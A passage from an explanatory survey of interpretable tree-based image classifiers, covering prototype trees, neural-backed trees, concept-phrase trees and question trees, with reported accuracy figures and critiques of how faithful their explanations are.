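A patch may still mean something different from what it seems to show. One node separates gray catbirds from black terns by a green leaf, because terns usually appear against sky or water in the training photos. Such a patch reveals a bias in the model. In other cases, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model matched two patches by color, shape or something else. Patches near the root were often less clear, probably because they have to divide many species into two groups. Each cell of the grid is the output of many network layers, so it can also depend on pixels outside the patch.

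Nauta and colleagues suggest extending the method to wave patterns in sensor data. A similar tree for speech could use short audio clips as prototypes, which a person could listen to. It wouldn't need phones named in advance, unlike the phonetic trees in older speech recognizers. The listener would still have to work out whether a clip matched in pitch, loudness or the speech sound itself.

### Names for groups of classes

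Words are easier to read than patches, but someone has to check that they fit. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) introduced neural-backed decision trees, which turn the last layer of a neural network into a tree. That layer has one list of weights for each class. The software groups classes with similar weights and gives each inner node the average weights of the classes below it. At every node, it multiplies the image's features by the weights of each branch, adds up the results and converts the totals to probabilities. It then picks the leaf with the highest path probability. Extra training improves the network's decisions at the inner nodes.

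The trees lose little or no accuracy with some networks, but more with others. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, the tree reached 97.55% and the network 97.62%. On the full ImageNet collection, the tree reached 76.60% and the network 77.23%. Yang and Wang (2024), in *Language Model as Visual Explainer*, tabulate a larger gap on ImageNet for a smaller network, which reached 69.76% by itself and 65.27% as a neural-backed tree.

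A path might read "animal, mammal, cat". After building the tree, the software takes these names from WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns. For each node, it looks up the most specific term that covers all the classes below. WordNet has few terms for what things look like or where they occur, such as "cylindrical" or "aquatic". In *Making decision trees accurate again*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) report that they could find names for only some of the nodes in large ImageNet trees.

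The researchers tested the nodes' names on classes absent from the training data. If a node really separates animals from vehicles, it should send a turtle to the animal side even when the training images contained no turtles.

| Names of the two branches | New classes | Network | Neural-backed tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 71 | 66.08% | 74.79% |
| Placental or vertebrate | 36 | 45.50% | 54.89% |
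| Carnivore or ungulate | 19 | 51.37% | 67.78% |
| Motor vehicle or craft | 9 | 69.33% | 77.78% |

The tree did better than the network in all four tests, as Wan and colleagues emphasize, but the nodes' names are only approximate. The animal node sent a quarter of the new images the wrong way. "Placental" and "vertebrate" aren't alternatives, because all placental mammals are vertebrates, and 55% accuracy is close to guessing if both sides have equally many images.

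Two of the same researchers later led work on a stricter check. In *SegNBDT*, Wan, Ho and colleagues (2020) describe the rules of the earlier trees as "only hypothesized". They built trees that classify every pixel of a street scene, then removed one kind of object part at a time and measured how much each node's accuracy fell. This test connects a node to something visible, which a name from WordNet can't do. For the node that separates cars from everything else, removing doors lowered accuracy the most, but removing headlights had the largest effect relative to their size.

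However, removing an object cleanly is difficult. When the researchers blacked out all the car pixels, a network's accuracy on cars fell only from 53.1% to 35.9%, because the outline was still visible. Shuffling the pixels lowered it to 32.4%. The network could apparently still use the shape or the surroundings, so these tests may underestimate how much a part matters.

Wan and colleagues also tested whether the paths help people. Participants saw explanations for three images and had to find the one the model had misclassified. They gave 237 correct answers out of 600 with tree paths and 87 out of 600 with saliency maps. The researchers call this nearly three times better, but guessing would give about 200 correct answers. The paths left out the last decision, where about 37% of the tree's errors occur, so the task was partly impossible.

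In another survey, participants classified very blurry images with the help of two models that disagreed. One model's predictions were explained with a tree path and the other's with a saliency map, and each model was right in 30% of cases. Participants agreed with the tree in 312 of 600 answers and with the other model in 167. The researchers count this as improved trust, but it could equally be a reason for concern, because the readable path made a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

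### Concepts, attributes and questions in words

Some recent trees use phrases in the tests themselves. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, start with CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as lists of numbers in the same space. Each node has a small set of phrases written by a language model, and the software measures how similar the image is to each phrase. The branch probabilities are

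$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(\tilde z\, \tilde C_v^{\top})\, W_v}{T_v}\right),$$

where $\tilde z$ represents the image, $\tilde C_v$ the phrases, $W_v$ their learned weights and $T_v$ the sharpness of the decision. The path shows which phrases had the most weight at each step.

The choice of phrases can have almost no effect on the result. The formula multiplies the image's list of numbers by $\tilde C_v^{\top} W_v$. If there are as many independent phrases as numbers in that list, training can choose $W_v$ to make this product equal to any table of weights. Random words would work as well as sensible ones. A model might recognize cats by their similarity to "body paint" or "doors" and still be accurate. Researchers call this leakage, because the similarity scores carry information unrelated to the meaning of the phrases.

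Wang and Paschke limit leakage by giving each node only a few phrases. They report that their trees match the accuracy of models that use all the phrases at once, and that random phrases help the trees less. This makes the names more credible, but a similarity score still doesn't prove that the image contains what the phrase describes.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses a tree to measure leakage. It first grows the tree on yes-or-no concepts, such as "has a red throat", then tries to split each leaf further using the exact scores for the concepts. If this separates the classes better, the scores contain information that the yes-or-no answers don't. The paper measures leakage as the reduction in entropy, which is how mixed the classes are. For example, if a leaf has equally many images of two species and a score separates them perfectly, the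 leakage is one bit.

Yang and Wang use a language model to describe what another network has learned. For every class, the language model writes a tree of attributes, such as "fins" for a shark. The software collects 5 to 30 example images of each attribute and runs them through the network. It removes attributes whose examples resemble few training images, and uses the language model to add more detail to common ones. To explain a prediction, it finds the attributes whose examples are most similar to the image and shows the paths to them in the tree.

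The network chooses the class first, and the software then searches only that class's tree, so these paths don't affect the prediction. When the network mistook a white shark for a killer whale, the explanation included "wide tail flukes", which the shark doesn't have. This can help a developer find the error, but it doesn't show that flukes caused it.

Yang and Wang measure faithfulness by how close the network's representations of the attribute examples are to those of the images. Their method adds and removes attributes to reduce this distance, so a good score is expected. Its explanations matched trees written by people better than the alternatives did, but scored only about 30 out of 100 on CIFAR-10. Retraining the network with the attribute trees raised its ImageNet accuracy from 69.76% to 70.28%.

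The most readable paths consist of ordinary questions and answers. In *MYOPIA*, Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026) had language models write trees of questions about images, and a person then corrected the trees. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, receives the image and one question at a time. Each answer determines the next question, so the model follows exactly one path, and that path produces the prediction.

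The researchers tested three models on four datasets, and in all twelve combinations the tree was less accurate than asking the model directly for the class. On MNIST, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 34.6%. Of the three models' 3,000 answers on these digits, 1,779 were right only when the researchers asked directly, and 43 were right only with the tree. A tree for ten digits needs about three questions per image, and a single wrong answer rules out the correct digit. If each answer has a 70% chance of being right, all three will be right only 34% of the time.

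The models often had the knowledge to answer the tree's questions but couldn't apply it to the picture. Their answers were 9.5 to 13.8 percentage points more accurate on average when they had only the name of the class than when they had only the image. *Decomposing Visual Classification* (Elmansoury, Mesabah and Grossmann, 2025) had reported a similar pattern, in which a model scored 98.2% on knowledge of the tree but still classified images better without the tree. Some of the loss in accuracy in the newer study also came from answers that the software couldn't match to a branch.

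Even splits keep a tree shallow, but questions that divided the classes more evenly tended to be slightly harder to answer. Mesabah and colleagues suggest choosing questions that a model can answer from the image and letting it recover from early mistakes. Better vision-language models would probably also narrow the gap, since the three they tested were no longer among the strongest in 2026.

### The alternatives compared

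The accuracy figures below come from different datasets, so they are comparable only with the figure in brackets in the same row.

| Tree | What a node computes | What the path shows | Reported accuracy | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree, 2017 (Frosst and Hinton) | Weighted sum of all pixels | One filter per node, drawn as an image | MNIST: 96.76% (network: 99.21%) | One path represents the prediction well enough |
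| Sparse oblique tree, 2024 (Hada and colleagues) | Weighted sum of a few network features | Weights of the features | 16 ImageNet classes: 92.10% (network: 93.21%) | The network's features have a meaning people can find |
| Tree-LIME, 2019 (Shi and colleagues) | Whether a region is present | Regions of the image | Within 0.05 of the classifier's probability in four cases | The tree behaves like the classifier near this image |
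| ProtoTree, 2020 (Nauta and colleagues) | Similarity to a patch from a training photo | Patches that are present or absent | 200 bird species: 82.2% (best other model: 87.5%) | The match is about what the patch seems to show |
| Neural-backed tree, 2020 (Wan and colleagues) | Similarity to groups of classes | Names of the groups | ImageNet: 76.60% (network: 77.23%) | The names fit what the nodes separate |
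| Attribute tree, 2024 (Yang and Wang) | Similarity to example images of an attribute | Attributes of the predicted class | ImageNet: 70.28% (before retraining: 69.76%) | The attributes influenced the network's prediction |
| Concept Flow Model, 2026 (Wang and Paschke) | Weighted similarity to several phrases | Phrases with their weights | About equal to models without a tree | The scores reflect the meaning of the phrases |
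| Question tree, 2026 (Mesabah and colleagues) | A model's answer to a question | Questions and answers | MNIST, GPT-4o: 34.6% (direct question: 91.5%) | The answers are true of the image |
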